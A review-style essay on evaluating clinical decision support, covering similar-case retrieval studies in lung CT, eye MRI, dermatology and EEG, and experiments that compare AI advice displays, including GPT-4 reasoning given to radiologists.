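Researchers can judge a system that retrieves similar past cases by whether the retrieved patients had the same disease as the new one, whether clinicians find the scans similar, and whether clinicians make better decisions after seeing them. Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on another. The scan of a past patient with the same disease may look so different that the radiologist ignores it, and the scan of a patient with a different disease may look similar enough to mislead her. Even a good match won't improve her decision if she already knew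 the diagnosis.

Researchers can check whether the diagnoses match without involving clinicians. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier evaluations of one lung system, which reported accuracies of 80% and 93.3%. Both evaluations tested the system on scans from its own archive, so its accuracy would probably be lower for new patients.

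Choe, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, studied whether scans that a computer system retrieves as similar also look similar to radiologists. The system searched an archive of 600 CT scans of people with obstructive lung disease, which makes it hard to breathe out. It compared scans by the amount of emphysema (destroyed lung tissue), the size of the damaged areas, the thickness of the airway walls and the number of small blood vessels near the lung surface. For each of 50 test scans, it retrieved the five closest matches, and two chest radiologists graded how similar each one looked to the test scan.

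The radiologists gave 64.8% of the retrieved scans a 4 or 5 out of 5, meaning that at least two features looked similar. The share fell from 81% for the closest scan to 50% for the fifth. The radiologists agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Although they used the same criteria, one gave a 4 or 5 to 76.4% of the scans and the other to 53.2%.

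These figures are probably a little high for new patients. Each test scan came from someone whose earlier, nearly unchanged scan was in the archive, and the system found that earlier scan for about two thirds of the test scans. If both radiologists gave all of those earlier scans a 4 or 5, then about 59% of the scans it found from other people got a 4 or 5. Nobody made a diagnosis in this study, so it is unclear whether a scan rated 4 is similar enough to help.

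### Large gains for readers with no other help

Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, reported the largest effect on diagnosis. Three final-year medical students and three radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) diagnosed 50 CT scans that covered 24 lung diseases. Two months later, having received no feedback, they diagnosed the same scans in a new order with Similar Patient Search. They could name up to three diseases for each patient, and an answer counted as correct if it included the right disease.

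The students went from 18%, 28% and 44% correct to 84%, 82% and 90%. The residents went from 56%, 56% and 70% to 94%, 90% and 96%. Both groups also had to identify the main visual pattern in each scan from a list of ten:

| | Pattern, unaided | Pattern, with retrieval | Disease, unaided | Disease, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 60.0% | 83.3% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Residents | 76.0% | 85.3% | 60.7% | 93.3% |

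Pogarell and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, which gave three points for naming only the right disease, two for naming one other disease as well, and one for naming two others. With the software, the students averaged about 2.9 points per correct answer, so they usually named only the right disease, and the generous scoring doesn't explain the gains.

Without the software, the students recognised the pattern twice as often as the disease. Much of their difficulty was therefore in getting from a pattern to a diagnosis. To help with this, the software provided similar scans, a list of typical signs for each disease, textbook entries, and a filter for clinical facts such as whether the patient smokes. The readers knew each patient's age, sex and main symptoms in both rounds, but in the first they had no reference material to look these facts up in, so a textbook with a good index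 might have produced part of the gain.

The choice of cases also favoured the software. Pogarell and colleagues picked representative scans and included only diseases that the archive covered, so every patient had a disease that the software could return.

Haubold and colleagues tested a prototype of the same product with five residents, who had between 6 and 26 months of experience with CT. The residents diagnosed 50 scans without any reference material and did so again at least three months later with the software. Their accuracy rose from 18.4% to 33.6%. One resident improved from 6 correct answers to 19, and another only from 10 to 11.

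With the software, residents were right 93% of the time in one study and 34% in the other. Haubold's residents were less experienced, and they knew nothing about the patients except age and sex. Haubold and colleagues think the missing clinical information may explain why they still got so many cases wrong. That fits the idea that similar cases are most useful to someone who can combine them with facts about the patient, but the two studies also used different scans.

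People who read the same scans twice may do better the second time because they remember them or have learned more. To check this, Haubold and colleagues had three residents reread the scans a year later without the software, then again on the same day with it. Their scores rose significantly with the software, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole gain, although the residents also benefited from an immediate second look at each scan. Haubold and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show whether the software is better than a well-written book.

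### When radiologists can look things up anyway

Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, tested what retrieval adds to the books and internet that hospital radiologists already have. Eight radiologists in Vienna, four residents and four fully trained, each read 27 scans without the retrieval software and, about a year later, 27 different scans with it. They could use any other source they liked both times.

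The software was a research prototype from the company contextflow. Experts had labelled its archive of 6,542 scans with visual patterns but not with diagnoses. For a marked region, the software showed similar scans for the three most likely patterns, along with a list of possible diseases and links to Radiopaedia.

Röhrich and colleagues report that reading time fell by 31.3% (p < 0.001) and that "overall" accuracy rose from 34.7% to 42.2% (p = 0.083). But these two accuracy figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up:

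| | Accuracy without the software | Accuracy with it | Average time without | Average time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked something up | 34.7% of 95 readings | 42.2% of 154 | 398 s | 264 s |
| Looked nothing up | 52.9% of 121 readings | 58.3% of 60 | 186 s | 115 s |
| All readings | 44.9% of 216 readings | 46.7% of 214 | 279 s | 222 s |

With the software, the radiologists' accuracy rose by more than 5 points both in readings where they looked something up and in readings where they didn't, but by less than 2 points over all readings. This happened because they looked things up much more often when they had the software. They probably used it for cases of medium difficulty, which they would otherwise have diagnosed without help. These cases were easier than the ones they had always looked up, but harder than the ones they still diagnosed without help. Moving them from one group to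 the other can raise the average accuracy of both groups even if no diagnosis changes.

The estimated 31.3% time saving has the same problem, because the researchers adjusted for whether the radiologist looked anything up. The unadjusted average time fell by about 20%, which is still useful, though some of the saving may come from an extra year of practice.

Böttcher and colleagues also allowed other sources, but they had only two residents and 28 patients. They divided the patients into two sets of 14, and each resident read each set twice:

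| | First set of patients | Second set of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reading | 35.7% (no retrieval) | 53.6% (retrieval optional) |
| Later reading | 46.4% (retrieval required) | 53.6% (retrieval optional) |

Böttcher and colleagues' main result is a rise in accuracy from 35.7% to 53.6%, which was not significant (p = 0.302) and compares different patients. On the same patients, the residents went from 10 correct answers out of 28 to 13, and all three extra correct answers came from one resident. Three answers are too few to support the paper's conclusion that the software improves accuracy.

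When the residents had to use the software, they spent about half as long looking at the first set of scans and more than twice as long on research. The total time per patient did not change significantly. They might have learned more from the similar scans, or examined their own patient's scan less carefully.

An expert radiologist read all 28 scans with the software and considered its results relevant to her diagnosis in 27 of them. The residents considered them relevant in 32 of 61 readings. Yet in just 16 of 24 scans, the first retrieved case matched a visual pattern in the region the expert had marked. A clinician's judgment of relevance is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the retrieved cases match.

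Böttcher and colleagues suggest marking several regions per scan. For the resident who did this, the first search result matched 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the resident who usually marked only one. But a result counted as a match if it shared at least one pattern with the marked regions, so marking more regions makes a match more likely even if the search is no better.

### Lesions in and around the eye

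The best evidence that retrieval adds something to ordinary reference tools comes from *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025). Lesions in the eye and the orbit (the eye socket) are rare, so most radiologists have little practice with them. At a Berlin hospital, 36 radiologists each diagnosed eight patients from MRI scans, four with retrieval software and four without. Half of the radiologists had the software for the first four patients and half for the last four, so practice should not favour either condition. In both conditions, they could also use Google, Radiopaedia and other references. A specialist who did not know whether the software had been used then judged whether each diagnosis would have led to the right treatment.

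The radiologists were right in 91 of 144 readings without the software (63.2%) and 106 of 144 with it (73.6%). The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 21 percentage points. Average reading time was nearly the same, at 260 seconds without the software and 257 with it.

Rumberger and colleagues put more weight on a different comparison, which groups the readings by the tools that the radiologists chose to use:

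| Tools used | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Only ordinary references | 55.9% | 334 s |
| Only the retrieval software | 70.6% | 236 s |
| Both | 83.3% | 396 s |

These figures have the same weakness as those from Vienna. Without the software, the radiologists used no reference in 43 readings, and the published counts imply that they were right in about 80% of those. With the software, they used no reference in only 11. Many cases that they would have recognised without help therefore moved into the retrieval group and raised its average. The comparison between 63.2% and 73.6% avoids this problem because it counts every reading.

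With the software, accuracy rose for 21 of the 48 patients, stayed the same for 18 and fell for 9, so the average hides some harm. For three patients, two out of three radiologists were right without the software and none were right with it. With so few readings per patient, some of these changes must be due to chance. But Rumberger and colleagues warn that a radiologist may treat a retrieved case as stronger evidence than it is, and suggest displaying the software's uncertainty next to the images.

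They also found no clear relationship between how well the software retrieved cases of a disease and how accurately radiologists diagnosed it. This is another reason to measure decisions directly.

### Why the gains differ so much

The studies of lungs and eyes differ in ways that probably matter more than the software:

| | Readers | Other sources allowed | Same person read the same scans twice | Accuracy without → with retrieval |
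|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell and colleagues, students | 3 | No | Yes | 30.0% → 85.3% |
| Pogarell and colleagues, residents | 3 | No | Yes | 60.7% → 93.3% |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 | No | Yes | 18.4% → 33.6% |
| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 | Yes | No | 44.9% → 46.7% |
| Böttcher and colleagues, same patients | 2 | Yes | Yes | 35.7% → 46.4% |
| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 | Yes | No | 63.2% → 73.6% |

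Readers gained 15 to 55 points when they had nothing else to consult, and 2 to 11 points when they had other sources. Access to other sources can't be the whole explanation. Rumberger and colleagues mention a 2022 lung study by Choe, Hwang and colleagues that also allowed other references and found a rise of 14.8 points, from 46.1% to 60.9%. However, that study took its test scans from the retrieval archive.

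These studies don't clearly show that beginners benefit most. The students in Pogarell's study gained more than the residents, but they had more room to improve. In Vienna, accuracy hardly changed for residents (48.1% to 48.6%) and rose slightly for fully trained radiologists (41.7% to 44.9%). In Berlin, the senior radiologists did much better when they used only retrieval than when they used only ordinary references, but again, they had chosen which tool to use.

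In the studies by Pogarell, Haubold and Röhrich, some of the authors worked for the company that made the software. This is a reason to want independent replications, especially of the largest gains, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### When the neighbours amount to a prediction

Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, tested image retrieval on close-up photographs of skin lesions. Eight residents and one experienced dermatologist each sorted 100 images into seven categories, such as melanoma and nevus (an ordinary mole). A day later they saw the same images upside down, each with the six most similar images from an archive, which had coloured borders showing their diagnoses.

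The researchers had used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's prediction, to improve the search. Training the network on each photograph together with its map raised the share of closest matches with the right diagnosis from 77% to 84%, averaged over the seven categories. The readers never saw the maps, so the experiment tested a better search rather than a new kind of explanation.

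The nine readers' average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. But choosing the most common diagnosis among the six retrieved images would have been right 89.2% of the time, and only two of the readers did better. The display therefore worked much like a prediction from a nearest-neighbour classifier. A reader could have improved just by counting the coloured borders, without comparing any images.

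Accuracy is also a slightly odd measure here, because almost 80% of the test images were moles. Someone who always answered "mole" would have been more accurate than the average unaided reader, but would have missed every melanoma. The numbers of each kind of mistake are more useful:

| | Unaided | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed, out of 64 | 21 | 14 |
| Other lesions wrongly called melanoma | 171 | 81 |

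Both kinds of mistake became less common, so the readers didn't improve only by answering "mole" more often. They corrected 224 wrong answers and abandoned 20 right ones. In 12 of those 20 cases, the new answer matched the majority of the retrieved images, which looks like over-reliance.

Prototype-based models also combine past cases with a prediction. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), Barnett, Guo and colleagues applied one to EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The model helps clinicians classify patterns on a range that includes seizures. Clinicians who do better with such a model may have learned from comparing the recordings, or they may just have followed its classification. To tell which, researchers need a group that sees the classification without the past cases. None of the lung,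 eye or skin studies had such a group, although Tschandl and colleagues had compared showing similar past cases with showing probabilities in an earlier skin-cancer experiment.

### Letting the clinician say what is similar

*Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), a review of retrieval in radiology, gives examples of how the right kind of similarity depends on the doctor's question. For a diagnosis, the shape and structure of a lesion matter most. To judge whether a treatment is working, a doctor needs patients whose lesions changed in a similar way over time. In an emergency, the location of the lesion may matter more than either. According to the review, no existing radiology system lets users choose which kind of similarity to search by.

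In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) studied SMILY, a search tool that lets pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, refine what "similar" means. If a pathologist is interested in how the glands in a sample are arranged, but the search returns samples that share only its colour, she can steer the search towards the arrangement of the glands.

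Refinement could make retrieved cases more relevant, because the pathologist can use information about the patient that the software lacks. It could also make them more misleading, because a pathologist who keeps adjusting the search until the results look right may end up with cases that only match her first guess. A designer could reduce this risk by keeping the original results on the screen or by always including the best match for a rival diagnosis.

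Similarity is harder still to define for recordings that change over time. *Between patterns and predictions* describes a research prototype that finds patients whose EEGs developed in a similar way and shows those patients' reports. Its developers say that before any clinical use, researchers would have to compare the system's measure of similarity with clinicians' judgement in a prospective study, one that follows new patients.

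### Obstacles to everyday use

The clinicians in these reader studies diagnosed past patients, and their answers did not affect anyone's care, so the benefit to patients in routine care is still unknown. Spada and colleagues' research plan places prospective studies in several hospitals at a later stage, after the field has built better archives and agreed on how to measure relevance, with pilot use in hospitals to follow.

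Spada and colleagues also write that no commercial retrieval system exists for clinical radiology. This seems to be a mistake, since both Pogarell and Böttcher describe Similar Patient Search as commercially available. Their claim that few hospitals use retrieval is better supported. They give several reasons, starting with the archives.

A retrieved case is useful only if its diagnosis is right. Spada and colleagues want archives that record what later happened to each patient, and in which tissue samples, laboratory tests or genetic tests confirm each diagnosis. Ordinary hospital archives contain many scans whose only diagnosis is a radiologist's opinion. If that opinion was wrong, a close match can lead the next radiologist to repeat the mistake. Even the skin image collection that Gassner and colleagues used had laboratory confirmation for only just over half of its cases.

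Radiologists most need past cases when a disease is rare, but a single hospital may have only one or two. Combining archives from several hospitals would help, though differences between scanners and patients can make a search less reliable. Sharing cases also raises a privacy problem, because a retrieval system shows its users scans from real patients. Someone with an unusual disease and a distinctive series of scans may be easy to identify even without a name, so these cases are often the hardest to share.

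An archive may also lack normal scans. The one Böttcher and colleagues used had none, so the software would suggest a disease for any region, even a healthy one. The residents still recognised all the healthy patients, but a less experienced user might not.

Spada and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Park and colleagues in which nine readers classified a pattern of lung scarring more accurately, and agreed with one another more often, when they saw the three most similar scans. Greater agreement is valuable only if the readers agree on the right answer. Readers who see the same retrieved scans can also make the same mistake, which makes a second reader less of an independent check.

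The extra time seems manageable. Haubold's residents took 205 seconds per scan without the software and 251 with it, but the difference shrank to 7% in the second half of the scans as they got used to it. In the studies that allowed other sources, readers took no longer overall with retrieval, because it partly replaced other searches.

Spada and colleagues note that US and EU regulations mainly address software that gives a yes-or-no answer, and that it is unclear how they apply to software that returns a ranked list of past patients. A regulator can compare a yes-or-no answer with the true diagnosis, but to evaluate a list of cases, it would also have to consider what doctors do with them.

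## Experiments that change only the presentation

A reader study with and without retrieval can show that the software helps, but not whether displaying a probability or a single diagnosis from the same network would help more. To find out, researchers keep the model and the cases fixed, randomly vary what people see, and compare their decisions. Because every group uses the same model, a more accurate model can't explain why one group does better.

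An experiment can isolate the effect of presentation only if the displays differ in form but not in content. In their trial of prediction sets, Cresswell and colleagues made sure that both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often. Other experiments have been less strict, so their results are harder to interpret.

### One classifier as a table, a tree or a list of rules

Suppose a classifier flags every patient who has low blood pressure, and every patient over 65 who has a fever. A developer could write it as two if-then rules, as a tree that splits on blood pressure first, or as a table with a row for each combination of values. All three flag the same patients, so they have the same prediction error. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared how easily people could understand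 models in such formats.

But a person can understand a model and still decide badly with it, so the later experiments measured decisions. For example, a physician may follow every branch of a decision tree and still make the wrong decision because the tree is wrong about her patient.

In theory, most explanations shouldn't improve decisions at all. Guo and colleagues, in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider explanations that a system computes from the inputs X and the prediction Ŷ. They prove that such an explanation Z adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both:

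R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

As before, R is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only what is in the brackets. If X contains everything the model used, the prediction adds nothing either. So a designer who expects an explanation to help must believe that people miss something in the inputs, which is reasonable for a doctor looking at a skin lesion. The ideal decision-maker also knows how inputs and outcomes are related across all patients, whereas a doctor has to learn this, partly from past cases. The theorem doesn't show which form of output will help the doctor most, so someone has to test that on people.

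### One skin-lesion network, several displays

The most thorough test of this kind is *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020). They trained a neural network to sort close-up images of pigmented skin lesions into seven categories, three of which they counted as malignant. They then recruited 302 raters from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners.

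Raters worked through batches of 28 images, four from each category. They diagnosed the images first without help and then with one of these displays:

- the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the network's probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, chosen by the same network
- the share of earlier human raters who had picked each diagnosis

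| Display | Effect on accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No help | | 5.6 s |
| Seven probabilities | 63.6% → 77.0% | 4.6 s |
| Probability of malignancy | No improvement | 5.2 s |
| Similar images | No improvement | 16.5 s |
| Earlier raters' choices | Improvement | 4.5 s |

The seven probabilities raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points (95% interval 11.5 to 15.2). The similar images took more than three times as long to use and didn't help. Raters could enlarge the small pictures but rarely did, and they did so less often as they went on.

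Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the form of support should fit the task. A probability of malignancy may be useful for deciding whether to take a biopsy, but a rater can't tell from it which of seven diagnoses to choose. They describe the similar images as neither simple nor concrete, because a rater has to work out the diagnosis from the resemblances. They also caution that one of the many other designs for image retrieval might still help. They mention tools that let the user refine the search, like the one Cai and colleagues built for pathologists.

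The displays also contained different amounts of information, which explains part of the result. The probability of malignancy is the sum of three of the seven probabilities. A lesion with a 50% chance of melanoma and a 20% chance of basal cell carcinoma gets a score of 70%, and so does a lesion with those two figures reversed. Even an ideal decision-maker would name the correct diagnosis less often if shown only the sum.

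The image display similarly left out how common each diagnosis was among the closest cases overall. It always showed the four closest images from each of the seven categories, so every diagnosis had equal space on the screen whatever the network predicted. This is neutral decision support with seven options instead of two.

In the skin study by Gassner and colleagues, by contrast, readers saw the six closest images overall and became much more accurate. They could count the diagnoses to infer the network's prediction, and then follow it. The readers and images also differed between the two studies, but the rule for choosing the images is a likely reason why one found a large gain and the other none.

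This also affects how to interpret the success of the seven probabilities. Each batch contained equal numbers of each category, so the raters should be compared with the network's average accuracy across categories, which was 77.7%. Raters with the probabilities scored 77.0%, so on average they would have done about as well by copying the network's top answer. According to the abstract, good support makes people more accurate than either physicians or AI alone. The clearest evidence for this is that combining several raters' answers with the network's probabilities gave the right answer 81.0% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the network alone on the same images.

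The probability of malignancy influenced raters, even though it didn't improve their choice among seven diagnoses. When they switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis, they did so at an average probability below 25%, not 50%. They seem to have used this low threshold, without being told to, because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. The displays might have ranked differently if raters had been asked whether to remove the lesion.

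### Who changed their minds, and what happened when the advice was wrong

The least experienced raters changed their diagnosis in 26.0% of cases after seeing the seven probabilities, and the most experienced in 14.7%. Less experienced raters also tended to gain more, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.18). Experts gained about 13 points on images where they had been unsure and nothing on images where they had been confident. Tschandl and colleagues inferred confidence from speed rather than asking raters, and counted an answer as confident if the rater gave it faster than her own average. If that measure is sound, experts have some idea of which cases they find hard, which a doctor needs to know to use a model selectively.

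In a follow-up with 155 raters, the researchers altered the probabilities for some images so that the network appeared to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median rater's accuracy rose by 9.5 points with the real probabilities and fell by 6.3 points with the altered ones. Raters at every level of experience did worse with the altered probabilities than they had without help.

This is over-reliance, and a network's real errors might cause more of it. A random wrong diagnosis is often implausible for the lesion in the picture, whereas a network tends to confuse conditions that look alike. However, most of the advice in the test was unaltered, so raters had good reason to trust it.

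The test used only the seven probabilities, so it can't show whether the display that helped most when the network was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Similar images might have protected raters by letting them see that the lesion looked nothing like the suggested diagnosis, or they might have made the wrong diagnosis more convincing. A hospital choosing between displays would want to know how much each one helps when the network is right and how much harm it does when the network is wrong.

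### A lesson for students from the network's attention maps

Tschandl and colleagues also used the network without a display, by mapping the image regions that contributed most to its predictions. In the category of pigmented actinic keratoses and early carcinomas, the network gave unusually high weight to the skin around the lesion. The ratio of background to lesion activity was 0.48 for this category and 0.32 for the others.

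The researchers suspected that the network was picking up sun damage. Long exposure to ultraviolet light causes actinic keratoses, so the surrounding skin always shows damage. People tend to look at the lesion and ignore the background. To see whether people could use this clue, the researchers gave 189 fourth-year medical students a half-hour introduction and a test of 25 images. The lecturer then explained the clue, and the students took the test again. Their accuracy rose from 32.5% to 47.3% on actinic keratoses and from 55.2% to 59.1% on all the images.

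Six of the 25 images showed actinic keratoses, and the improvement on those six accounts for about 3.6 points of the overall rise. Accuracy on the other images therefore stayed about the same or rose very slightly. It would have fallen if the students had simply become more inclined to answer "actinic keratosis". Seeing the same images a second time may have helped a little, and no group repeated the test without the lesson.

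The lesson conveyed more information from the model than its output provides, as Lipton had hoped some procedure would. Much of the lesson's content came from dermatologists, however. The maps showed only where the network was sensitive, and the researchers had to supply the idea of sun damage. The maps didn't show that the network uses sun damage, but the clue would be useful to students even if the network doesn't use it.

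### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested more displays on a task that people are very bad at. Participants read hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the fake ones. The model, a linear classifier that adds up a weight for each word, was right on 87% of the test reviews.

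Each display had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for correct answers. Some saw only an explanation:

- "Highlight" marked the ten words in the review with the largest weights.
- "Heatmap" marked the same words in darker or lighter shades according to their weights, without showing which answer they supported.
- "Examples" showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one.

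Others also saw the model's answer. In this table, all the displays after the first include it:

| Display | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Model's answer | 61.9% |
| Model's answer and examples | 69.7% |
| Model's answer and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Model's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (Model alone) | 87.0% |

When people didn't see the model's answer, highlights and heatmaps helped slightly. The examples, another form of neutral support, didn't make a significant difference. Unlike Liu and colleagues' study of butterflies and X-rays, this experiment included a group that saw no examples. At least for fake reviews, two labelled neighbours were of little use to people who had to work out the similarities themselves.

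Lai and Tan suspect that even the small benefit of the heatmaps depended on the practice reviews. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" and "I" in the fake practice review and looked for the same pattern in the others. Without that practice review, the highlighted words might have meant nothing to her or the other participants.

Once participants saw the model's answer, explanations raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points. But the highest accuracy came from a display with no explanation, only a statement that the model was good. This suggests that explanations worked mainly by getting people to follow the model. Participants with a heatmap followed 78.7% of its answers. If they had followed right and wrong answers equally often, they would have been correct this often:

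0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2%

Their actual accuracy was 72.5%, so recognising the model's mistakes added only about one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, the 61.9% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer corresponds to following it about 66% of the time.

Lai and Tan also tried a heatmap that marked random words. Participants followed the model 73.4% of the time with it, significantly more than with no explanation and significantly less than with the real heatmap. The choice of words to mark therefore had some effect, but much of the increase seems to come from showing any heatmap at all.

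The researchers then told some participants that the model's accuracy was 70%, 60% or 50%, although its answers were the same as before. Even people who read that it was about 50% accurate followed it more often, and were right more often, than people who read nothing about its accuracy. With two possible answers, random guessing would also be right 50% of the time. When the statement added that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed it about 10% less often. The two statements give the same information, so this comparison isolates presentation better than most. Lai and Tan don't recommend false accuracy statements in practice, but the result suggests that users may misunderstand true ones too.

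### What the explanations could have added

An explanation may fail to help because it contains nothing that people need or because people don't use what it contains. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the hotel reviews with a method for separating these possibilities. They estimated how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from the text of a review, how much of that gain is missing from people's unaided decisions (the idea behind ACIV), and how much better people did when they saw the explanation. They also estimated how much of each potential gain the explanation could provide without the text.

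Because every review is different, a naive estimate of the ideal would match each one to its true label and give a perfect score. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar reviews and choose a grouping that works nearly as well on held-out reviews as on those used to build it. The estimates therefore depend on the grouping. They are also based on reconstructed explanations, because the original dataset doesn't include the ones participants saw.

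By these estimates, the examples and the heatmaps each carried between 40% and 50% of the information in the text. They carried between 26% and 39% of the information that people's own judgements lacked. So both had something to offer. The actual changes in accuracy were:

| Explanation, shown with the model's answer | Gain in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| Examples | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
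| Random heatmap | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

Guo and colleagues observe that all three explanations reliably helped, which they say makes sense because people did so poorly at the task on their own. But random highlighting contains no information about whether a review is fake. Most of the gain from the real explanations may therefore have come, like the gain from the random one, from people deferring more often to a model that was usually right.

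Their theory suggests why. Someone who knows nothing about how the text or the model's answers relate to the truth cannot judge the answer or the explanation. Participants were nearly in that position, since they could identify fake reviews only 51.1% of the time. They could decide how much to trust the model in general but could rarely tell which of its answers to trust.

For the beer and book reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, by contrast, the same analysis showed that nearly all the explanations contained almost no information that people's own judgements lacked. Their effects on accuracy ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this before the experiment. They recommend collecting unaided decisions first and then choosing an explanation that adds to them, which would be cheaper than running a full trial of an explanation that can't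 help.

They also returned to the chest X-rays and heart dysfunction, and compared the nearest past cases with SHAP and a similar method called LIME. The past cases carried more information about the outcome, but none of the explanations added much to the radiologists' decisions, which the researchers had again inferred from written reports. Even the most informative kind of explanation can add little to what a radiologist has already seen in the image.

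### Rules against examples

Some experiments compare ways of explaining the same piece of advice. *Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compares rules and examples as explanations from a system that advises people on managing their diabetes. A rule gives the threshold behind the advice. For instance, the system might recommend a lower dose of insulin because the person plans to exercise for more than half an hour. An example describes an earlier situation in which the same advice turned out to be right or wrong.

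According to unsigned notes on *Evaluating XAI*, participants who saw rules were better at identifying the factor that had determined the advice, but neither rules nor examples enabled participants to predict what the system would advise next. The notes also describe rules as factual statements that do little to convince people that the advice is correct.

Knowing which factor decided a piece of advice is useful to someone who has a reason to reject it. If a person is told that her planned exercise decided the recommended dose, and she has just cancelled the exercise, she can see that the dose no longer applies. Lipton's student gets the same advantage from hearing about the conference deadline. A past case shown as an example would give this advantage only if the person could tell which of its features mattered.

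### Radiologists and GPT-4's reasoning

A language model can write its explanation in prose, which a radiologist may be better at checking than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed each diagnosis in their own words.

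The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group had no advice. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in the form of a single diagnosis, a differential diagnosis with five ranked possibilities, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. "Followed" in the table means that the radiologist's answer matched GPT-4's first or only diagnosis. Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct:

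| | Single diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Gain over no advice, in points (95% interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| GPT-4's accuracy | 75% | 65% (first), 80% (all five) | 80% |
| Average length of the advice | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Followed when right | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
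| Followed when wrong | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning outperformed the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the differential diagnosis by 9.7 points (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct GPT-4's mistakes.

The groups didn't see the same advice in different forms, though, because the researchers prompted GPT-4 separately for each format and it gave different answers. With 20 cases, 80% accuracy means 16 correct answers and 75% means 15. Each case counts for 5 percentage points of a radiologist's accuracy, so one extra correct answer from GPT-4 could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

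The proposed mechanism also fits the data poorly when one compares reasoning with a single diagnosis. If reasoning helped radiologists catch mistakes, they should have followed wrong advice less often when it came with reasoning. They followed it 30% of the time with reasoning and between 25% and 31% of the time without. Radiologists given the differential diagnosis followed a wrong first suggestion much more often. Even that comparison is uncertain, because GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, and radiologists may have given some of the same wrong answers without its advice.

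Spitzer and colleagues made several adjustments to check whether the format itself mattered:

- They controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. Reasoning kept its lead, with odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times those with a single diagnosis (p = 0.016). For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, this means about 79%.
- They controlled for the length of the advice, the time radiologists took and the length of their answers. The gain from reasoning over no advice shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6, and its lead over the single diagnosis shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5. The differential diagnosis came out 4.8 points worse than no advice.
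- They controlled for the radiologists' experience and skills. Reasoning still beat no advice, by 15.1 points. The paper gives an identical estimate of 7.0 points for two different comparisons, so its lead over the single diagnosis after this adjustment is unclear.
- They kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Reasoning then had no significant advantage.

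The last check comes closest to holding the advice fixed. In these cases, radiologists were right 89.6% of the time with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with a differential diagnosis and 94.0% with reasoning, compared with 77.6% without advice. Judging by the percentages, only eight cases seem to have remained, and most radiologists got them right in every condition. Spitzer and colleagues fairly point out that this check leaves out the cases where the advice made more of a difference. The check is weak evidence that format doesn't matter, but it doesn't support the claim that reasoning is better.

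The adjustment for length and time could instead understate the format's effect. A display can work by making people take longer or think about more details, and controlling for time removes that part of its effect. The true effect could be larger than 2.5 points, but it could also be close to zero, since the groups were small and might have differed in skill by chance.

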